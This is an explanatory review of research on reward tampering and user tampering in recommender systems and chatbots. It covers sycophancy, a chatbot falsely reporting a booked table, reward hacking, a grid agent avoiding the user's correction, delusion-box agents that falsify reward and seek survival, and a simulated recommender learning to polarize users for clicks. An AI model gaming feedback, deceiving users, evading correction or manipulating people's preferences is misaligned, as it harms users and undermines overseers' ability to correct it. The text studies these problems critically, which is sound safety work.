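# Reward tampering through the user: how reinforcement-learning systems can change people so that reward comes more easily

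## Background: systems whose reward comes from people

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The reward can come from fixed rules, as in a board game, but in a news feed, streaming service or chatbot it often comes from what a person clicks, watches, rates or approves. Such a system may be able to collect more reward by changing the person than by serving them. Researchers call it user tampering when a system changes a user's preferences, opinions or beliefs in a way that raises the system's later reward.

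### Reinforcement learning in a news app

Suppose an app shows a reader one article each time she opens it. The *state* is the information the app has at that moment: her past clicks, the time of day and the available stories. The *action* is the article it shows. The *reward* is 1 if she clicks and 0 if she does not. The *policy* is the rule, learned in training, that gives each possible action a probability in each state. The policy is close to random early in training, but after enough visits the app shows football articles to people who click on them.

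Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, used the same 1-or-0 reward on records of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page. Their algorithm, which took account of who the reader was, drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard algorithm that did not. It treats each visit as a separate problem, picking the article with the best prospects for that reader and learning from the result. It does not model how today's article affects the same reader tomorrow.

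Reinforcement learning in its full form does represent that effect. Today's action can alter tomorrow's state, and training aims at the total reward over many steps. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, writes the aim as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where π is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, and the symbol 𝔼 means an average over everything that chance might bring. T is the *horizon*, the number of steps of reward that count. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9, with one visit a day, a click tomorrow counts for 0.9 of a click today, and a click the day after for 0.81. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the sum finite when there is no last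 step, and it fits the ordinary preference for rewards that come soon.

The horizon can decide which article is best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stand-alone story has a 50% chance of a click today and doesn't change the reader, so her chance of clicking stays at 50% on each of the next two days. The opening part of a serial has only a 40% chance today, but showing it raises the chance to 60% on each of the next two days. With a horizon of one step, the stand-alone story scores higher, 0.5 to 0.4. With a horizon of three steps and γ = 0.9, the serial scores higher, 1.426 to 1.355. The sum counts only clicks, so it would be the same whether the later clicks came from a reader who was enjoying the serial or from one whom a frightening story had left anxious for updates.

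Some news recommenders are rewarded for more than the next click. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes one, tested in a commercial news app, whose reward combines clicks with a measure of how often the reader comes back. The motive for such rewards is usually benign. According to *Improving News Recommendations through Hybrid Sentiment Modelling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the designers of DRN, a news recommender with this type of reward, argued that it helps to avoid monotony and keep up with readers' changing interests.

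### Clicks, ratings and comparisons

Designers usually take a human reward from engagement, from users' ratings, or from paid annotators.

Engagement is what people already do on a platform, such as clicking, watching and staying, so data on it is plentiful and easy to collect. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026), which reports a live test on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, uses clicks because they are more frequent and steadier than signals such as follows or gifts. Other companies use more elaborate measures than click counts. In *GenPage*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe an internal Netflix system that scores every title on a user's homepage. A series that someone binge-watches in one night scores higher than a film watched for ten minutes, and a title that the user abandons scores below zero. Netflix tunes these scores through live experiments so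 that they track long-term satisfaction, and the reward for a page is their sum. When the paper was written, Netflix had not deployed the version of its homepage model that learned from this reward by reinforcement learning, but it was using a version that learned from the same scores by a simpler method.

Ratings are more explicit and much scarcer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that one update to ChatGPT's model added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a chatbot's message. Only about one message in a thousand gets one.

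Paid annotators, by contrast, typically see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, following written guidelines. Han and colleagues argue for using hearts instead, because annotators may not share the priorities of everyday users. The choice also matters for user tampering. When annotators supply the reward, a system gains nothing in training by changing the people who will later use it. When the reward comes from clicks, thumbs or hearts, the system can affect its own reward by changing the users who give it.

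### RLHF and the reward model

Training a chatbot can take far more judgements than people have time to make. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore uses a *reward model*, which is trained to predict how people would rate an output and then used in their place. Lambert describes the standard recipe in three steps. First, developers train a language model on example answers until it can follow requests. Next, they collect people's comparisons of pairs of answers and train the reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write answers that score well.

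Comparisons contain no scores, so the second step needs a way to get from one to the other. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for a prompt x depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, and a response that leads by two points gets about an 88% chance. Training fits these probabilities to the annotators' recorded choices by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$. Reward models can also learn from other kinds of feedback. Meta's model predicts the probability that a message will get a heart, and Netflix's predicts the reward of a homepage that no user has yet seen.

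RLHF for chatbots usually has a horizon of one, meaning that each episode ends after the model answers a single prompt and receives a score. With this setup, an answer earns no reward for making the user easier to please later, though it can still earn reward for pleasing the user dishonestly now. Lambert notes that developers can also model a conversation of several turns with a longer horizon.

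### Three ways to earn more reward from a person

A system can raise this kind of reward by serving the person better. For example, the news app learns that a reader follows her local council and shows her the report on last night's meeting, which she clicks on because she wants to read it.

A system can also earn reward by misleading the user about what it has done. For example, a chatbot fails to book a table but tells the user that the table is booked. She presses thumbs-up and learns the truth only when she arrives at the restaurant. The chatbot has been rewarded without giving her what she wanted or changing what she wants. This is an example of *feedback gaming*, which means winning positive feedback by deceiving, flattering or pressuring a user, without necessarily changing them in a lasting way.

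The news app can also change what a reader wants. It shows a reader with a mild interest in crime a long run of alarming crime reports. She grows worried, opens the app more often, and clicks on stories she would once have skipped. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case from social media, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that feed algorithms influence users' emotional state to produce more "likes". The paper offers no evidence for this hypothesis.

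The line between acceptable and objectionable ways of changing people is blurry. Someone who comes to like chess after reading a series of good articles has also changed, and few people would object.

*Sycophancy*, the best-known of these faults in chatbots, means telling people what they want to hear rather than what is accurate or good for them. Lambert suggests that it can come from preference data that gives too much weight to supportive or confident answers relative to accurate ones. A chatbot that praises a weak business plan is gaming feedback. If months of such praise convince the user that his judgement is excellent, and he then rewards agreement more readily than before, the praise has become user tampering.

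None of this requires an intention. In OpenAI's description of its own procedure, the model writes responses, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The update reinforces whatever accompanied a high rating, for whatever reason. For example, Meta's users tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received one. When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot heavily on predicted hearts, it began to say goodbye to people who had given no sign of leaving. No engineer asked for this, and the chatbot need not have had a plan. Everitt and colleagues make the general point with a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, "competence often precedes comprehension". A policy that makes readers anxious could arise in the same way, if anxious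 readers clicked more and training gave credit for those later clicks.

### Reward hacking and reward tampering

The misplaced goodbyes are a case of *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits a flawed measure to score well without doing what its designers intended. The flaw may not be visible at first. Lambert reproduces an experiment from 2022 in which researchers split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. One model supplied the reward, and the other was used only as a check. Scores from both models rose until roughly 150,000 training samples, after which further gains on the model supplying the reward no longer carried over to the other. Lambert links this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

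*Reward tampering* is an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. Everitt and colleagues separate the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers want done, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. Tampering weakens or breaks the link between the two. Their definition excludes merely gaming a reward function, which is hacking. The Meta chatbot was hacking, because the reward model stayed the same during training and the chatbot drifted towards text that scored well because of the model's flaw. A news app would be tampering if it found a way to rewrite its own click counter.

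An app that changes its readers' preferences is harder to classify. It counts real clicks accurately, but those clicks depend partly on preferences that the app has altered. Everitt and colleagues call their social-media case tampering, assuming the task was to serve useful content. Others dispute whether a user is part of the reward process at all. In practice, the problem differs from ordinary reward hacking because a more accurate measure may not help. An app that recorded its readers' current wishes perfectly could still gain by giving them wishes that are easier to satisfy.

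### What would count as evidence

Three claims about user tampering are easy to confuse. One is that the incentive exists, meaning that under a given reward and horizon, a policy that changes the user earns more than one that leaves the user alone. This can be settled mathematically, but the result holds only as far as the assumed model of the user does. Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what, and these can be used to prove that such an incentive is absent but not that it is present.

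Even when a system could earn more reward by changing its users, training may not teach it to do so, because a real algorithm has limited data, tries only some of the possible actions, and often optimizes only the immediate reward. Experiments with simulated users are enough to test whether it learns to.

To show that these systems change real people, researchers must measure people before and after they use one, and compare them with a group who used something else. A rise in clicks or hearts is not enough evidence, because better service would also increase both.

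## Early theory: agents that interfere with their own reward, 2011 to 2021

Early work on reward tampering concerned idealized agents that could interfere with the source of their own reward. It had little to do with users, but by the end of the decade researchers were applying the same reasoning to content feeds whose reward comes from people.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined an agent with a "delusion box", their name for any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its own inputs. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a small program for the box. The box applies this program to the incoming observation, and the agent sees only the result. The initial program leaves observations unchanged.

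A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent can program the box to report 1 at every step, whatever happens outside. It may not be certain at first that it has such a box. Let p be the probability it gives to having one, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has the box but doesn't use it. Using the box is then worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the full reward. Using the box is therefore better once

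$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box will switch to it by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists.

Ring and Orseau argued that two other agents would also use the box, one that tries to observe that a goal has been reached and one that tries to predict its next observation correctly. The exception was an agent that seeks knowledge, because it can learn nothing from a box that shows only what the agent has programmed it to show.

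The reinforcement-learning agent needs to falsify only its reward, so it can still observe the world. This matters in the second half of the paper, where the environment can also overwrite the agent's code. Once the agent has fixed its reward at the maximum, it can lose reward only if the program keeping it there is overwritten. Ring and Orseau argued that, in a simplified case with two possible programs, the agent would behave exactly like one whose only goal was to survive.

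These claims concern the incentives of a perfect planner. The agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, and the paper contains "statements" and "arguments" more often than theorems and proofs. We can learn little from it about what an ordinary training process would find.

As a remedy, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent's goals be based on its model of the world instead of its raw observations. This requires an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that an agent without one has simpler problems. For example, it might shoot itself because it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

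### Russell's conjecture about click-maximizing feeds

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) argued that social-media feeds were already raising their reward by changing their users. He wrote that algorithms that maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item, do so by making users' preferences more predictable rather than by simply showing them what they already like. A predictable user is easier to supply with things they will click on. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. The consequences he listed included the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of NATO.

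Russell states all this as fact, but he supports it only with an endnote in which he cites no data and reasons from types of algorithm. He says a simple supervised learner, which fits its predictions to recorded examples, may not have the effect unless the company also uses A/B testing, in which it tries different versions on different groups of users and keeps the one that does best. Bandit algorithms, such as the one Li and colleagues used at Yahoo, and reinforcement-learning algorithms "will have this effect" if they track the user's state or history.

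At most, this is an argument that training would find the incentive, not evidence that users have changed. Even as an argument about training, it seems too confident. The Yahoo algorithm, for example, gives an article no credit for a click it causes the following week. The remark about A/B testing is more persuasive. A test that runs for several weeks does count those later clicks, so a company could end up choosing the version that changes its users, even if that version's algorithm optimizes only for the next click.

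Some readers in the AI safety community asked for evidence. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2021, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing...*, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell described but doubted that current ones did. Its author expected any gain from making people more predictable to be small compared with noise and with the gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguished changing what someone wants from telling them about something new. A viewer who discovers a YouTube channel and watches ten more of its videos has become easier to predict, but her tastes may not have changed.

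The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah criticised worries about recommender systems more broadly, without naming Russell's book. He thought armchair reasoning about companies' incentives was enough to raise the hypothesis but not to conclude it was likely, and that the data he had seen did not favour it.

Two years after his book, Russell belonged to a project that reviewed the evidence on recommender systems. Its review, *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021), described the findings as "very mixed": some studies found significant harmful effects, some found small ones, and some found none. Nearly all the researchers had worked from outside the platforms, using public data or their own experiments, and Knott and colleagues judged that none of these methods could properly test whether a recommender caused a change in its users. The companies already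 ran experiments that could test this, in which different groups of users received different versions of a recommender, but they used them mainly to measure engagement.

### Ways to tamper with a reward

In an analysis published in 2019 and revised in 2021, Everitt and colleagues set out to specify exactly when an agent has a reason to tamper. They divide the process that produces a reward into parts. A *reward function*, usually a computer program, turns information about the world into a number. Sensors or other sources supply that information. People may also have a way to correct or retrain the function.

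*Reward-function tampering* means inappropriately influencing the reward function. For example, a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Everitt and colleagues compare this with experiments from the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains, and kept pressing it until they forgot to eat.

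When people train the reward function through feedback, an agent can also influence the function by interfering with that feedback. This is *feedback tampering*, which the paper treats as a form of reward-function tampering. The reward function may run as written and still reward the wrong things, because the agent has affected what the function learned or prevented someone from correcting it.

*Input tampering* gives the reward function false information without changing the function itself. For example, a self-driving car might discover a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. The delusion box is another example. Everitt and colleagues point out that if an agent steers by the same observations that determine its reward, falsifying them may leave it unable to find its way around, so it has some reason to keep them accurate. This doesn't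 apply to Ring and Orseau's agent, and the reason disappears if the reward function has a separate sensor.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams to find out which kinds of tampering could benefit the agent. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for a reward, and a circle for any other relevant variable. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision. Arrows never form a loop, so anything that changes over time gets a new circle at each step.

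In a diagram of the news app, today's choice of article is a square, $A_1$. The reader's interests tomorrow are a circle, $S_2$, and tomorrow's click is a diamond, $R_2$. If articles can affect interests and interests can affect clicks, the diagram contains the path

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$$

An *instrumental goal* is an outcome that the agent pursues because it leads to reward. Everitt and colleagues require that the agent can bring the outcome about and that the outcome raises the agent's reward. Making the reader more interested in crime is an instrumental goal for the app only if its articles can increase that interest and the increase would bring more clicks.

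In the diagram, both conditions can hold only for something on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Tomorrow's weather may affect how much the reader clicks, but no arrow leads from the articles to the weather, so changing the weather cannot be an instrumental goal. An alarming article may keep her awake, but if no arrow leads from her sleep to a click, keeping her awake can only be a side effect, not an instrumental goal.

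Some paths reach the reward only through the agent's later decisions. Suppose the app asks the reader which topics she likes, and her answer affects clicks only by helping the app choose the next article. The app's only reason to influence her answer is then to make it more informative, because it gains nothing by pushing her towards a particular answer.

Everitt and colleagues stress that a diagram can never prove that an instrumental goal is present, because an arrow from articles to interests means only that interests *can* depend on articles. The same diagram fits a reader whose tastes shift with every story, one whose tastes never change, and one whom crime stories put off the news altogether, so that showing those stories would lower the reward. To tell these readers apart, a researcher needs numbers for the strength and direction of each effect, which the diagram doesn't contain. They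 therefore claim only that a standard reinforcement-learning agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function.

Even a proof that a goal is absent depends on the diagram having the right arrows. If the designer of the news app assumes that articles do not affect readers' interests and leaves out that arrow, the path from $A_1$ to $R_2$ disappears and so does the apparent incentive, although the articles may still change real readers' interests.

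### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example supplies the missing numbers. An agent moves around a small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area, and pushes objects by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. At each step the agent receives

$$R_t=\theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in goal area})+\theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

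The two θs are the *reward parameters*, which set how much each object is worth. The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the parameters start out swapped, so the agent earns reward for delivering rocks.

Another square represents the user. When the agent visits it, both parameters change to their intended values. Each parameter also has its own square, and its value switches between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on that square. The designers rely on the agent to visit the user's square and avoid the parameter squares, but nothing in the reward makes it do either.

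The table shows the reward per step from three courses of action after the agent has delivered the objects, in a simple case with one rock and one diamond.

| What the agent does first | θ for rocks | θ for diamonds | What it delivers | Reward it receives | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user and leaves the parameters alone | +1 | −1 | Rock | 1 | −1 |
| Visits the user | −1 | +1 | Diamond | 1 | 1 |
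| Avoids the user and steps on the diamond parameter | +1 | +1 | Both | 2 | 0 |

A standard agent therefore does best to set both parameters to +1, collect both kinds of object, and avoid the user, whose correction would make collecting rocks lower its reward again. Because we know exactly what each square does, we can tell that the arrows in this example represent an actual incentive.

A second version of the grid illustrates input tampering. The reward now depends on how many diamonds the agent's camera shows in the goal area, and the camera covers only four squares. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain square, as if it had taped a picture over part of the lens. It earns the most reward by filling all four squares of the view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

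Everitt and colleagues worked out what an optimal agent would do in these grids but did not train one to see whether it would learn that behavior. They also proposed several designs that remove the instrumental goal under stated assumptions, and named practical algorithms and experiments as the next step.

The user in the grid always wants diamonds. The agent can avoid being corrected, but it cannot persuade the user to like rocks, so the grid leaves out an important part of user tampering. The paper's formal analysis also assumes a fixed intended task. Everitt and colleagues note that whether an agent has tampered depends on which parts of the world we regard as the reward function. If the parameter squares were simply features of a game, stepping on them would be good play. Similarly, whether an agent tampers by changing a reader's preferences depends on whether we regard those preferences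 as part of the reward function.

### Systems that change the population they are tested on

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained systems in experiments where the users could change. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in the data it will later receive. In a recommender, this can happen because some users leave or because the same users click on different things.

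Such a shift can be harmless or even the purpose of a system. An effective collision alarm, for example, makes collisions rarer and so changes its own data. Krueger and colleagues were concerned with shifts that raise a system's score in a way its designers did not intend. They noted that this could happen wherever training uses human feedback.

They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learning algorithm would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited training. Developers often rely on incentives staying hidden. The simplest way to keep them hidden is to make a system short-sighted, or *myopic*, by training it only on its immediate reward, so that it should gain nothing from changing its users.

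To check this, Krueger and colleagues built "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner will almost certainly exploit an incentive if its algorithm reveals one. In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on this choice and the previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
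| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains an agent half a point now and loses it a full point at the next step. An agent that always defects gets −½ per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here, because the agent gives up reward now to put the world in a state that gives more reward later. A recommender does the same if it gives up a click today to make a reader more likely to click tomorrow. The agents in the test had a discount factor of 0, so they should have defected, and with ordinary training they almost always did.

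The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which tunes learning algorithms by training many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate.

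Each learner was still adjusting itself only to immediate reward. But some happened to cooperate more than others, and by the time the method compared the learners, that earlier cooperation had put them in a better position. They scored well, so the method copied them. The copying step therefore selected for the long-term benefits of an action. Larger populations made this more likely because they contained more of these unusually cooperative learners.

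A company that keeps the winner of a long A/B test is selecting among short-sighted recommenders in the same way.

Cooperation appeared even when the method compared learners after every step, so long intervals were not the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method was also responding to a correlation. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so its current reward tends to be higher. They found the same effect in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that uses no population and estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time despite a discount factor of 0. This required a specially chosen starting point, without which the algorithm always learned to defect.

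A second unit test used supervised learning, where the system makes predictions and receives no reward. The task was to predict two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But guessing more than 0.5 for one removed the randomness from the other at the next step, which made it easier to predict. Systems trained in the ordinary way passed this test too, but population-based training could again lead to high failure rates.

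Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender, a small neural network, learned to predict which article a user would click. Showing an article at the top of the page always increased that user type's interest in the topic. The more a type of user liked the top article, the more often users of that type came back.

They trained groups of 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, and repeated the comparison 20 times. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The mix of users also shifted faster, and a single type of user typically dominated after a few hundred steps. Greater accuracy did not explain all of these changes. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those from population-based training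 caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. Below 60% they caused less, which suggests that only fairly accurate recommenders could exploit the incentive to change users.

Krueger and colleagues wrote the rules of this simulation so that users changed regardless of what the recommender did. The experiment tested whether the training method made them change more. It did, but only when the types of user were about equally common at the start and loyalty shifted faster than interests. They call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality".

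Their proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners between several copies of the environment. A learner that gives up reward to improve one copy has moved on before the improvement arrives, so a competitor benefits instead. In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of only ten learners compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. All the Q-learning runs passed with context swapping.

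In the simulated recommender, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in users when combined with population-based training, and without that training it mainly made learning worse. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuited to this setting because users start out identical across the copies but soon diverge, so a recommender that has adapted to one group may then have to serve another with different tastes.

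The recommenders in these experiments were also simpler than the ones that had prompted much of the concern. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) pointed out in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that Krueger and colleagues had not tested deep reinforcement learning, which combines reinforcement learning with large neural networks. Researchers were by then applying it to news and social media.

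## Recommender systems that learn to change their users, from 2021

Kasirzadeh and Evans set out to fill this gap. They presented an early version in 2021 and published the final paper, with a formal definition of user tampering and an experiment, in 2023. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, users changed no matter what the recommender showed them. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, users became more partisan only if the recommender showed them articles from the other side, so the recommender could learn either to cause this change or to avoid it.

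### A preference the system cannot see

A recommender records what people click on but not why. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical records for them, so it treats them as being in the same state. If it shows them both an article on federal politics, Alice is more likely to click.

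To represent the difference, they add a variable, $\theta^T$, for the interests and opinions that the recommender never observes. These affect how a user responds to recommendations, and recommendations may in turn affect them. A causal influence diagram of the system then contains the path

$$A_1 \to \theta^T_2 \to S_3 \to R_2$$

Today's recommendation, $A_1$, changes what the user will want tomorrow, $\theta^T_2$. This affects whether she clicks on tomorrow's recommendation, and the system adds the result to its records, $S_3$. The reward for tomorrow's recommendation, $R_2$, is 1 if the records show a new click. Because $\theta^T$ affects how the state changes and not how the system calculates its reward, Kasirzadeh and Evans call the problem "transition tampering".

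The diagram also contains the shorter path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_1$, in which a recommendation gets a click. They regard paths like this, which do not pass through the user's preferences, as intended and safe. This is true with respect to user tampering, but a misleading headline also gets clicks through this path.

### Learnable and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans define one term for whether the incentive exists and another for whether training has found it.

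User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if it has an instrumental goal, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, to affect the user's preferences at some time step. This means that the recommender can change those preferences and that the change would raise its reward.

A recommender *exploits* user tampering if its policy differs from the one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. If π is the policy it actually learned and π′ is the policy from that other world, the condition is

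$$\pi(s)\neq\pi'(s)\quad\text{for at least one state } s$$

Suppose a news app shows crime stories every morning to a reader who is growing more anxious. The app is exploiting user tampering if it would have learned to show her something else, such as football, in a world where the stories could not affect her. It is not doing so if it would still have learned to show her crime stories in that world because she would click on them anyway.

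The second definition depends on what shaped the policy, not on whether the user ends up better or worse off, so it has some odd results. It counts an app as exploiting user tampering if the app shows people a beginners' chess series because the series creates chess fans. It also counts an app that has learned to avoid crime stories because they put readers off the news, since the app would show more of them if they didn't have that effect. It doesn't count an app that makes its readers more extreme by accident, however much harm the app does.

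In their conclusion, Kasirzadeh and Evans write that learnability is "practically uniformly present" among leading recommenders that use reinforcement learning. Their diagrams are not enough to establish this, because they cannot show that changing real users' preferences would raise the reward.

### Five simulated users

In the experiment, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It gets a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.999, so the last click counts for almost as much as the first. The state records how many items the recommender has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked. It doesn't include the user's politics, so the recommender has to infer them from her clicks.

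The table gives each user's chance of clicking at the start.

| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Each time a left-leaning user sees a right-wing item, whether or not she clicks on it, the simulation permanently multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing items by a "polarization factor", a random number that averages more than 1. Right-leaning users react to left-wing items in the same way, while the centrist's chances never change. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the chance of a click at 0.75 because they thought it unrealistic for anyone to engage with every post from her own side.

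### When it pays to show people what they dislike

To see why a recommender might show people items they seldom click on, assume for illustration that the polarization factor is always 1.1. Assume also that the recommender already knows it is dealing with the strong left user. If it shows her k right-wing items and then left-wing items for the rest of the 30 steps, the expected number of clicks is

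$$0.1k+(30-k)\times\min\left(0.4\times1.1^{k},\ 0.75\right)$$

Showing left-wing items throughout gives 12 expected clicks. If the recommender starts with seven right-wing items, it can expect 0.7 clicks from them, but they raise her chance of clicking on a left-wing item from 0.4 to the cap of 0.75. The other 23 items then give 17.25 expected clicks, for a total of about 17.95. No other value of k gives a higher total.

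Whether tampering yields more clicks also depends on the horizon. The first right-wing item loses the recommender 0.3 expected clicks, because it has a 0.1 chance of a click where a left-wing item would have had 0.4. It also raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing item by 0.04, so the recommender needs eight later items to make up the loss. Tampering therefore first yields more clicks at a horizon of nine items, with 3.62 expected clicks against 3.6 without it, compared with 3.18 against 3.2 at a horizon of eight.

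The incentive also depends on how strongly users react. Over 30 recommendations, tampering with this user earns more reward only if the polarization factor is above about 1.026. Below that, the recommender earns the most by showing her the left-wing items she already likes. We can't determine whether real people are above or below this threshold by analyzing the algorithm alone.

### What the recommender learned

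Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender with Q-learning, the algorithm that had sometimes learned to cooperate in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. They used the simple version, which keeps a separate estimate of the value of each action in each state. Large platforms would need the "deep" version, which uses a neural network to make these estimates. Each training episode began with one of the five users, picked at random. After training, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the policy for 10,000 episodes with each user.

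With the two left-leaning users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the episode showing centrist and left-wing items, which let it identify their leanings. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing items, which these users rarely clicked on but which polarized them. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing items, which the polarized users clicked on. It did the reverse with right-leaning users. The centrist, whom it had no way to polarize, mostly got items that matched his original preferences.

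Retraining the recommender several times produced nearly identical policies. The policy also carried over to four users who were not part of its training: one on the extreme left, one on the extreme right, and two who leaned to one side but disliked centrist content. The recommender again profiled these users, then polarized them, then satisfied them.

Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, showing that the recommender exploits user tampering requires comparing it with one trained in a world without polarization. They did not report such a comparison and relied on the pattern of recommendations. This seems reasonable, because the right-wing items in the second quarter earned few clicks when the recommender showed them, and it did not show them to the one user they could not change.

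Kasirzadeh and Evans chose simple Q-learning because it has been proven to converge on the best possible policy, whereas deep Q-learning might have settled on a harmless policy even when tampering earned more reward. The proof assumes, though, that the state contains everything needed to predict what happens next, which is not true when users have hidden preferences. The choice makes the experiment a good test of whether tampering is the most rewarding strategy in this simulation, but weak evidence about whether a commercial system would discover it. They suggested repeating the experiment with deep Q-learning.

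Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the recommender with a crude rule that picks sources at random for the first ten recommendations, then always picks the source with the highest click rate so far. The rule earned a similar total reward to the recommender. They took this as a further reason for concern, because training repeatedly produced a policy that tampered with users even though other policies could earn about as much reward.

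But the crude rule also changes its users. About three of every ten random picks come from the opposing side, and at a factor of 1.1, three right-wing items would raise the strong left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing item from 0.4 to 0.53. The rule therefore polarizes people without having learned to, and then gets more clicks as a result. A better comparison would have been a rule that works out which side a user is on and never shows her items from the other.

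### The effect was built in

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulation, so the experiment provides no evidence that real readers react this way. A critic could add that an algorithm designed to find rewarding strategies was always likely to find the one they had put there.

They reply that they wanted to find out whether a recommender would tamper with its users if it had the chance, not to model polarization in detail, so they needed an environment where tampering was possible. This is a fair answer about training, because nobody told the recommender that it could polarize people or rewarded it for doing so, and it still learned whom to polarize and when to stop. They concede that the simulation was less helpful for understanding how tampering would appear in practice.

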